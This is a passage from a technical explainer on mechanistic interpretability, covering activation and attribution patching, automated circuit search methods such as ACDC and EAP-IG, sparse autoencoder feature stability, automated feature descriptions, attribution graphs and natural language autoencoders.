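For single heads, the compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which it made up about 70% of the lost effect, so a head that adds 1 to the logit difference would appear to add 0.3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked for compensation in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of ordinary text. The model partly compensated for the removal of many heads in the later layers, but removing one still had a small, noticeable effect. A sweep therefore tends to underrate these heads but may still detect them.

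The backup heads are harder to find because most of them do little on an ordinary run. They also vary in behavior. Wang and colleagues kept eight, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend to John. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to the two negative name movers, which were already in the circuit. These heads suppress names that earlier heads have promoted, so they suppress less once the name movers are removed. The other backup heads work differently, so a detector designed for one mechanism would probably miss the other.

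Path patching holds the other heads fixed while measuring a name mover's direct effect, which prevents the backups from responding but also hides their ability to compensate. To find the backups, Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers and repeated the whole sweep. A program could do this routinely by removing the most important heads after every sweep and then repeating it.

A program can't try every combination of heads to remove, because the 26 heads in the IOI circuit alone have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues searched for the worst cases in their completeness test, they instead built up each set of removed heads one head at a time. But the sets they found usually mixed heads from several groups, and the team could not interpret them.

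### Components that matter only together

Backup heads behave roughly like an OR gate, in which either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour. Noising one has no effect because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the behaviour, so denoising finds both. In an AND gate, the behaviour requires both components. Denoising one has no effect because the other is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks the behaviour.

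Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer produces "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. If a program denoises by restoring only the head's activation, the neuron receives "Nobel" without "Peace" and does not activate, so the head appears irrelevant even though the neuron depends on it. Restoring only the neuron's activation brings back "Prize", because the model computed that activation when both words were present.

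This is a reason to be careful with null results. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, says that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. But in the Nobel example, the head does carry relevant information, and one patch isn't enough to show it.

An obvious remedy is to patch in both directions. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyses circuits as combinations of AND gates, OR gates and adder gates, which add their inputs. It proves that noising can recover AND and adder gates completely, and that denoising can do the same for OR and adder gates. Running both roughly doubles the computation and needs no extra insight. Yet the same paper notes that most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they cannot fully recover OR gates. Conmy and colleagues had already seen this in a toy transformer,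 where ACDC and two other methods all failed to find both inputs to an OR gate.

Patching in both directions still changes only one component at a time, and some interactions are invisible to that. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, give a simple example. Summarise the output of an early head A as a number $a$, and the output of a later head B as a number $b$. Suppose that B normally responds to A along a straight line, $b = ma + c$, and that A's clean value is $a_0$. Now consider the term

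$$g = (a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

The second bracket is zero if one patches A and lets B respond, and the first is zero if one patches B, because A keeps its clean value. Two accounts of the circuit that differ by any multiple of $g$ therefore give the same predictions for every single-head experiment but different predictions for what happens when both heads change.

Real heads don't respond along an exact straight line, so the problem is less absolute in practice. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 recorded runs, each covering one pair of attention layers, in GPT-2 small and two much larger Qwen models. Patching one place at a time always had some sensitivity to the interactions they considered. But in 171 of the 185 runs, the predicted interaction would be more than ten times as visible (in mean square) with both places patched at once.

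They also propose a direct test. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the logit difference with A's output set to $u$ and B's to $v$, and let 0 stand for a head's clean output. One then computes

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

which is zero if changing B has the same effect whatever A is doing. Kadu and colleagues tried this with the S-inhibition heads as A and the name movers as B. In the median run, $T$ was only 2.62% of the size of a name mover's typical effect, though individual cases were larger. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts also found small interactions. A planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive, because most of the values for those heads were too close to numerical noise.

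This is moderately reassuring about the IOI circuit, but the test covers only part of how these heads interact. It sets the name mover's output by hand, so it can't show how an S-inhibition head changes what the name mover attends to, which is the S-inhibition head's main role in the published explanation. The test is also practical only for a limited number of groups of heads. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and Kadu and colleagues used 256 combinations of outputs for each pair on each prompt. They took their pairs from the circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced by hand, so they didn't have to search for pairs worth testing.

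## Gradient attribution and automated circuit search

Activation patching requires a separate run of the model for every change it tests. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, so patching each one on 500 pairs of prompts would take about 16 million runs. Larger models have more connections, and each run takes more compute. Researchers therefore use gradients to estimate the effects of all these patches at once, and programs to assemble the results into a circuit.

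### Estimating a patch from its gradient

Neel Nanda proposed a fast approximation called attribution patching. It starts from the clean run and estimates how a metric, such as the logit difference, would change if one activation took its corrupted value. Write $a$ for the activation in the clean run, $a'$ for the same activation in the corrupted run, and $M$ for the metric. The first two terms of a Taylor series give

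$$M(a') \approx M(a) + (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

The estimated effect of the patch is the change in the activation times the gradient, which is the rate at which the metric responds to small changes in that activation.

A program needs one forward pass on each prompt in a pair to get $a$ and $a'$ for every component. A single backward pass then gives all the gradients, because backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes a gradient at every component as it works back from the output. Processing 500 pairs therefore takes 1,500 passes.

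Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to the connections between components and named the method edge attribution patching (EAP). A component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so corrupting only the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ changes $v$'s input by the difference between $u$'s corrupted and original outputs. The estimated effect is that difference times the gradient at $v$'s input. The program ranks the connections by the absolute value of this estimate and keeps the top ones, up to a number the researcher chooses.

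The estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at its initial rate from $a$ to $a'$. Suppose the activation is a single number and the metric is $m(a) = \min(a, 1)$, which rises with $a$ until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. The clean value is 3 and the corrupted value is 0. The gradient at 3 is 0, so attribution patching gives $(0 - 3) \times 0 = 0$, and the component looks irrelevant. Real patching gives $m(0) - m(3) = -1$. In the other direction, from 0 to 3, the gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 3, three times the true change.

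Transformers have flat regions like this one. A head that puts nearly all its attention on one token will hardly respond to a small change in its query, even if a large change would move its attention elsewhere. Estimates can also be too large. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimated effects were typically about twice as large as the real ones and only weakly correlated with them ($R^2 = 0.27$).

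For a researcher screening a whole model, missing a component is worse than a false alarm, because flagged components are easy to check by patching and nobody will look at the rest. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components. They corrected for both and gave a way to bound the probability that the corrected method still misses something.

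Another remedy is to average the gradient along the way between the two values, a technique known as integrated gradients. In the example, the gradient is 1 while $a$ is below 1 and 0 from there up to 3, so its average is 1/3, and

$$(0 - 3) \times \tfrac{1}{3} = -1$$

which is the true change. A program can only sample the gradient at a limited number of points. With five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3) the estimate is −0.6, and with 100 it is −0.99.

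Hanna and colleagues combined this idea with EAP in a method called EAP-IG. They run the model on blends of the two prompts, made by mixing the vectors for their tokens in fixed proportions, and average the gradients:

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_v}\right|_{x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on them, and the gradient is taken at the input of $v$. Five blends were enough in practice, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP. Even a very large number of blends would not give the exact effect of patching one connection, because the activations inside the model don't move in a straight line when the input does.

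EAP-IG can also use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as its metric, which EAP cannot. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it suits any task because it compares the patched model's predictions with the original ones. EAP uses gradients from the clean run, where the two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence is therefore at its minimum of zero, its gradients are zero, and EAP would score every connection zero.

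### How ACDC builds a circuit

A ranking of connections doesn't show whether those at the top would work together as a circuit. ACDC uses real patching instead of gradients, and each of its tests takes account of what it has already removed. Conmy and colleagues describe the algorithm as follows:

1. Start with the full network and list its components from the output back to the input.
2. Take one connection into the first component on the list and replace what it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt. Connections removed earlier stay corrupted.
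3. Run the model and measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the reduced model's.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the component's other incoming connections, then move to the next component.

With a threshold of 0.01, for instance, the search removes a connection if doing so raises the divergence from 0.050 to 0.053, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.120. The threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total increase. Ten thousand removals that each added 0.0005 would raise the divergence by 5, which is very large, so someone still has to check how well the finished circuit works.

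Conmy and colleagues' clearest success was on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with two digits above 17. In the corrupted sentences, the first year ends in 01, which removes the reason to avoid low numbers. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Its result included all five types of component in their circuit, but did not show what those components do. The earlier researchers had worked out that some early components respond to the "17", while later ones raise the logits of larger numbers.

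Testing connections in sequence helps when a model has backup connections. Once ACDC removes one of two interchangeable connections, the other becomes essential, so ACDC keeps it. A method that scores each connection separately in the intact model would miss both.

The choice of metric also affected the results in a way that would have been hard to predict. On the documentation task, ACDC did well with a metric designed for that task, but on IOI it did worse with the logit difference than with the KL divergence.

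### Comparing the search methods

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks, measuring how well each recovered the connections in circuits that researchers had found by hand. EAP did better on two of the three, which is surprising because it only roughly approximates what ACDC measures exactly. On the documentation task, running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining connections did better than EAP alone, and the team recommended this combination.

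Agreement with a published circuit can be misleading, however. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's circuits often shared most of their components with reference circuits but didn't reproduce the model's behaviour. For subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet … are"), EAP's circuit failed completely until it had 1,000 connections, because it had left out the connection from the input to the first MLP layer, and little else works without that connection. EAP-IG included it, and its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's across six tasks. On IOI, though, when both methods used logit difference as their metric, their circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's logit difference, whereas circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 80%.

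Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that compares methods on the same tasks, prompts and models, up to Llama-3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. For each method they construct circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. Let $f(C_k)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the connections, with 1 meaning that it matches the full model's logit difference. One of their two scores is

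$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

which is 0 for a perfect method and about 0.75 for random circuits. EAP-IG did best on average. On Llama-3.1 8B it scored 0.01 for IOI and 0.00 for arithmetic. It did less well on a set of hard school science questions, with 0.22, where plain EAP scored 0.18. Scoring each connection by real patching did not always win either. It scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in a small Qwen model, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because real patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples.

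*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams submitted eight methods. One team averaged the scores from several methods. Another discarded connections whose estimated effect switched sign between samples of prompts, and also changed how it selected connections from the scores. The improvements were uneven. The second team's method lowered the IOI score in GPT-2 small from 0.03 to 0.02, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B it scored 0.45, against 0.09 for plain EAP.

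These scores give very little weight to small circuits, which are the ones people have some hope of explaining. Circuits with up to 2% of the connections cover only 2% of the range of sizes, so a method whose small circuits were all useless would lose only about 0.02 from its score. MIB's comparison also left out ACDC. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC with EAP-IG on Pythia models, at the circuit sizes that ACDC had produced. In models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC's. Using ACDC's sizes gives ACDC some advantage, but the gap is very large. It suggests that gradients are good for narrowing down a large model and less reliable for picking out the last few connections.

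MIB has a second track, which tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in a sum like 17 + 25. A person must first write down an algorithm that contains the variable. The program then swaps the supposed representation between two runs and checks whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions in activation space to match the variable, did best overall. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. For the carried 1 in Llama-3.1 8B, distributed alignment search was right 65% of the time at the best layer, compared with 58% for neurons and 55% for sparse autoencoder features. In Gemma-2 2B, it was right only 35% of the time. Such a low score could mean either that the method failed to find the variable or that the model doesn't add by carrying.

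### Learning to search

ACDC and EAP-IG start from scratch on each new behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single policy, a small network that chooses actions, to find circuits for many behaviours in GPT-2 small. The policy receives each connection's attribution score, the current circuit and that circuit's faithfulness. At each step it can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, remove all the connections out of one component, or stop. Training rewarded it for removing connections and penalised it heavily if faithfulness fell below a target.

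Khadka trained the policy on 12 behaviours (four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and the documentation task) and tested it on seven others. Without further training, it found circuits for all seven, with faithfulness between about 0.83 and 1. For the six behaviours with published components, the circuits contained nearly all of them. This overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit with several hundred connections may include a large share of the model's 156 heads and MLP layers anyway. Random circuits of the same size did not work at all, which is better evidence.

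The table gives the number of connections each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9 and the number of model runs it used to find them. EAP-IG has no column for runs because selecting connections from its scores requires no model runs.

| Behaviour | ACDC | ACDC's runs | EAP-IG | Learned policy | Policy's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
| Greater-Than | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 | 2,529 |
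| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 6,590 | 700 | 440 | 2,539 |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 9,599 | 2,000 | 700 | 2,551 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 | 2,446 |

ACDC found the smallest circuits for nine of the ten behaviours Khadka compared. EAP-IG came close on Greater-Than, where most of the computation runs through a few connections, but needed far more connections where the computation is spread out. The run count for the policy also excludes about 600,000 runs for training and roughly 40,000 more to adapt it to each of the last three behaviours in the table. So a policy can learn to search for circuits, but training one isn't yet worthwhile.

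The policy also searches only part of the model. EAP-IG first cuts the roughly 32,000 connections to 3,000 candidates, and Khadka had to leave out induction because a faithful circuit for it required about 16,000. As with ACDC, people still have to interpret each component.

### Automating the set-up

Other researchers have tried to automate the choices that people make before a search begins, such as how to treat token positions. Automated searches commonly add up a connection's effects at every position, so an effect of +100 at one word and −100 at another would cancel out. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this cancellation on IOI in GPT-2 small. Preventing it replaced 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% when only the sample of prompts changed.

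Scoring each position separately is easy if every prompt has the same structure. Otherwise, the positions have to be matched across prompts first. For example, a prompt about a war and another about the Black Plague have subjects of different lengths, so the starting year comes at a different position in each. Wang and colleagues defined roles by hand, such as "the second mention of the subject". Haklay and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, to do this. It proposed a set of roles for each of three samples of prompts, merged the three sets, and labelled the words in every prompt. A program checked that the labels covered the whole text in a consistent order, and the process started again if too many prompts failed.

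The language model did better when given some information about the network under study. For Greater-Than, it initially put all four digits of the starting year into one role. When the researchers marked the tokens with the largest gradients, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as human researchers had. With these marks, the circuits were about as faithful as those based on human roles, and slightly more faithful for IOI in Llama-3 8B. The human roles came from work on GPT-2 small and may not have suited the larger model as well.

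Here a language model makes a judgement that researchers used to make. The quality of that judgement depends on which model is used, since two other models, GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B, could not label the prompts well enough. Mistakes are fairly easy to catch, because poor roles tend to produce less faithful circuits.

Writing the contrasting prompts is harder to automate. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that runs circuit searches on models with billions of parameters, identifies this as the practical bottleneck that has largely confined the field to a few standard tasks. The toolkit uses templates to turn a user's dataset, such as a spreadsheet of questions and answers, into a task for circuit discovery. Templates can make the format consistent, but someone still has to decide what the prompts should contrast.

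People also still invent the search methods. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) presents one that accounts for interactions between components. According to its statement on the use of AI, the researchers came up with the idea, worked out the theory, designed the experiments and interpreted the results, and they had Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra reformat and debug code and run the experiments.

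### Limits of systematic search

Finding the best circuit can take too long for any computer, even if every measurement is exact. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that many versions of the problem in MLPs are NP-hard or harder. No known algorithm solves every large case of such a problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists think that none exists. Many versions stay hard even when the goal is only an answer guaranteed to be close to the best one.

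These are worst-case results, and the networks people train in practice may be easier. ACDC and EAP-IG find useful circuits in them, and researchers can measure how faithful those circuits are, but there is no guarantee about how much smaller the circuits could have been.

A less demanding goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one part whose removal would break it. Adolfi and colleagues showed that a program can do this quickly. It puts the connections in some order and removes the first half. If the behaviour survives, it removes more, and if not, it puts some back. Each test halves the remaining range, so 32,000 connections need about 15 tests. However, all but one of the circuit's parts might be useless.

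Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate stronger kinds of minimality with a toy network. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are each 0 or 1, and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for XOR, and the output is the XOR of all six components. Two equal values cancel under XOR, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$. The output is therefore always $x_2$.

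The smallest circuit is $v_1$ alone, but a program that removes one component at a time will never find it. The program can remove $v_6$, but removing $v_1$ loses the answer, and removing any of the other four leaves its partner uncancelled. It therefore stops with five components that all seem essential. To get further, it would have to remove components in pairs, and larger networks might require larger groups.

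Hadad and colleagues also address the risk that a circuit may match the model on every tested input but fail on a slightly different one. They join the model and the circuit into a single network with a shared input. Verification software then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every input in a region around the tested ones. A successful proof gives a much stronger guarantee than sampling. Their experiments used standard vision models from verification research, so the method is still unproven on large language models.

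In the toy network, $v_2$ and $v_4$ together also produce $x_2$, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$, and neither can be removed. Counting the similar pairs, five circuits reproduce the behaviour and have no removable parts. One copies $x_2$, and the other four recover it by cancelling $x_1$. Méloux and colleagues similarly found 85 perfect circuits in a tiny trained network. When they started from algorithms instead, more than one algorithm matched the network perfectly, and a single algorithm could match several different parts of it equally well.

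The completeness test from the IOI work, which removes the same parts from the model and the circuit, can narrow the choice. In the toy network, the circuit with five components passes and all the smaller ones fail. For example, without $v_2$ the model outputs $x_1 \oplus x_2$, but the circuit with only $v_1$ still outputs $x_2$. The extra components are part of how this network works, so the smallest circuit is a misleading description of it. Hanna and colleagues likewise expect relatively few circuits to be both faithful and complete. They add that testing completeness takes a lot of compute, and that it is unclear which removals to try.

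One could also argue that there needn't be a single right explanation, since any explanation that lets us predict or control what a model does may be good enough if that is the aim. This seems reasonable as long as the competing explanations make the same predictions. If their predictions differ on untested inputs, someone has to find those inputs and run the experiment, and neither ACDC nor EAP-IG has a step for proposing such an experiment.

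## Learned features and machine-written descriptions

The search programs described so far need people to choose the units beforehand and explain the results afterwards. Researchers can partly automate both jobs by training a small network to learn units from a model's activations, then having a language model describe each one.

### Learning the units

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form:

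$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $h$ is an activation, and $z$ contains one number for each feature in the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ keeps these numbers from going below zero and sets most of them to exactly zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that represents one feature. The reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is therefore a sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by how active the feature is, plus a constant. Training minimises

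$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the SAE for using many features at once, and $\alpha$ sets how heavy the penalty is. A common variant, the TopK SAE, needs no penalty because it keeps only the $k$ most active features and sets the others to zero.

Nobody has to specify in advance which features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should learn. A researcher still chooses the layer, the training text, the type of SAE, the dictionary size and how many features can be active at once. Training then runs without human judgement and produces a set of unlabelled directions.

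If those directions are the network's real units, a second SAE should find them again. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. They trained all 96 on the same activations in the same order, so the SAEs differed only in their random starting parameters. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical). About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in 5% or fewer.

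These shares depend a lot on the type of SAE and on how many features it can use:

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

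The standard SAE is the most reproducible but the worst at reconstruction, so a researcher has to decide which matters more. Longer training doesn't remove the instability. With up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share in the main set-up levelled off at about 8%.

The unstable features matter less than you would expect from their number. Deleting them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. They are also active less often, and their descriptions mention word fragments more often.

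Together, the unstable features cover roughly the same region of activation space in every run. If activations fill a plane, for example, two directions are enough to describe every point in it, but the same two directions rotated by 30 degrees work equally well, so an SAE may settle on either pair. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this instability with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, while features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism is enough to cause instability, though the team doesn't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model. For unstable features, the whole region is probably a better unit to study than any one direction in it.

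### Writing the descriptions

A single layer with 16,384 features has too many to label by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had already automated labelling for single neurons. GPT-4 read texts marked with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description of the neuron. A language model then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. Given the description "kitchen tools", for example, it should predict a high activation on "ladle" and a low one on "Tuesday". The description's score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

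The team ran this on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and a little over 1,000 of the descriptions, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, GPT-4's descriptions were worse than human-written ones, but more capable explainers scored higher. Having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its descriptions also helped. GPT-4 is now a very old model, but a better explainer can't solve the whole problem, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things and no short description would fit them. That was a large part of the case for switching to SAE features.

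A description can also score well and still be inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the method's highest-confidence descriptions by checking whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its description and on no others. It also intervened on the neurons to see whether they carried the described concept in the model's computation. The error rates were high, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

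Gerasimov and colleagues ran a more extreme check on a GPT-2 with random parameters, which had learned nothing. SAEs trained on this network still produced features whose descriptions could score well. This can happen because even a random network turns different words into different vectors, so a feature can track a word that the network does not use. Retraining the SAEs showed that the features were unstable, since few of them appeared again. Stability and description scores both take little compute, so there is little reason to report only one of them.

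### What a feature does to the output

A description based on activating texts covers only what activates a feature. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent called DAFI that also describes the feature's effect on the model's output. In one of their examples, a feature is active on words such as "cat" and "kitten" and, when amplified, makes the model more likely to write "cute" or "lovely". Neither "cats" nor "cuteness" is an adequate label for it. For each feature, DAFI describes what activates it, which words it promotes, and how the two are related.

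To test the first statement, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. Suppose that a feature responds to all cats. The description "animals" will do badly on the first set, because prompts about dogs don't activate the feature, and "kittens" will do badly on the second, because prompts about adult cats do. If $A$ is the share of intended prompts that activate the feature and $B$ the share of near misses that don't, the score is

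$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

A description with $A = 1$ and $B = 0.5$ scores 0.67, so a perfect result on one set doesn't make up for a bad result on the other.

To test the second statement, the agent amplifies the feature while the model reads a text that activates it, and records which tokens' logits rise and fall. The description scores higher for covering tokens that rise and lower for including tokens that fall. A language model then rates the third statement from 1 to 5. When a check fails, the agent decides whether to reword a statement or collect more evidence, and the process can run for up to ten rounds.

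On 100 features from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, DAFI scored 91.4% for inputs, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent. It scored 66.7% for outputs, compared with 27.8% for a method that describes the changed tokens without any revision. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, scored 94.0% for inputs and 54.8% for outputs on a smaller sample, but it used 13.3 million tokens per feature, while DAFI used about 0.76 million. Even at DAFI's rate, describing a dictionary of 16,384 features would take more than 12 billion tokens, so for now the method suits features that someone already has a reason to examine.

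The agent also improved with practice. It kept notes on revisions that had worked, and the share of new features that passed all three tests rose from 58% to 92% over 120 features, with most of the gain in the first 20.

Liu and colleagues then compared the input and output descriptions of 215 features for which both had passed. For 70.7% of them, the two meanings differed. Usually the meanings were sensibly connected, as in a feature that responds to "tourism" and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". For 7%, they found no connection. One such feature responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". The exact percentages depend on how strictly one defines the same meaning, and a language model helped with the sorting, but the results are a good reason to distrust the many published labels that are based only on activating texts.

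This may not require an agent. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a feature's likely inputs from the SAE's encoder and its likely outputs from the decoder, including effects that pass through later parts of the model. It does this with a fixed calculation, whereas DAFI depends on the agent's judgement at every round. Both methods need people to supply the SAE, and both describe only single features, so people still have to find out how the features combine.

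### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a way to connect learned features into circuits. They train a dictionary of features to reproduce what the MLP layers compute. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of the MLP layers from there on. For a particular prompt, the program keeps the attention patterns and normalisation at the values they had when the model read it, and it adds an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce. With all this fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, so the program can calculate it exactly:

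$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct routes from $s$ to the later feature $t$. The program draws these effects as a graph from the prompt's tokens to the predicted word and removes the parts that contribute little.

People do most of the remaining work, including grouping related features, which the program does not do. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the team put features related to Texas into one group and features that promote "Austin" into another, which reduced many features to a two-step account. They checked the account by replacing the Texas group with features for another state, which changed the capital the model named. A bad grouping can hide a step or suggest one that isn't there.

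Anthropic said at the time that understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. In a companion paper, the same team reported that it gained satisfying insight from its graphs for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Automating the graph had therefore moved the bottleneck to interpreting it. Both figures are more than a year and a half old and come from the people who knew the method best.

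*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* tries to automate the grouping. Its program tests each feature on prompts that vary one concept at a time and groups the features that behave alike. On two graphs about capital cities, the resulting circuits had an average replacement score of 0.53, meaning that features carried about half of the influence from input to output and error terms carried the rest. Two familiar examples are too few to show that the program would work on a prompt nobody has analysed. The score measures how much of the computation the features cover, so even a high score wouldn't show that the program had named the groups correctly.

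### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without a dictionary. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, turns a whole activation into a few short paragraphs of English. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

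1. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's vector. It writes a description, $z$, of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only that description and produces a vector, $R(z)$, which should match the original activation.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to $h$. To judge the result, the team compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation, $\bar{h}$:

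$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

FVE stands for "fraction of variance explained". An FVE of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of what it would be if you always guessed the average. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The objective doesn't reward truth or even readability. When the team started from plain copies, the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never been given an activation in that position. They first trained both halves on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. Without this step, some early runs turned into garbled text even while the reconstruction improved. The summaries are an important human contribution. Their style persists in the finished descriptions, and the team acknowledges that the summaries introduce unknown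 biases.

After that, an NLA needs no human judgement while it runs. People choose which layer and tokens to examine, then have to read the output and decide what to believe.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks with known answers, using NLAs for three Claude models. Performance rose during training, though sometimes only slightly, as when the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on one classification task. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so these results show that the descriptions carry information but not that they reveal anything hidden.

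An experiment on rhyme is more convincing. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two output vectors to the model's activation. When the added vector was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", although the intervention worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

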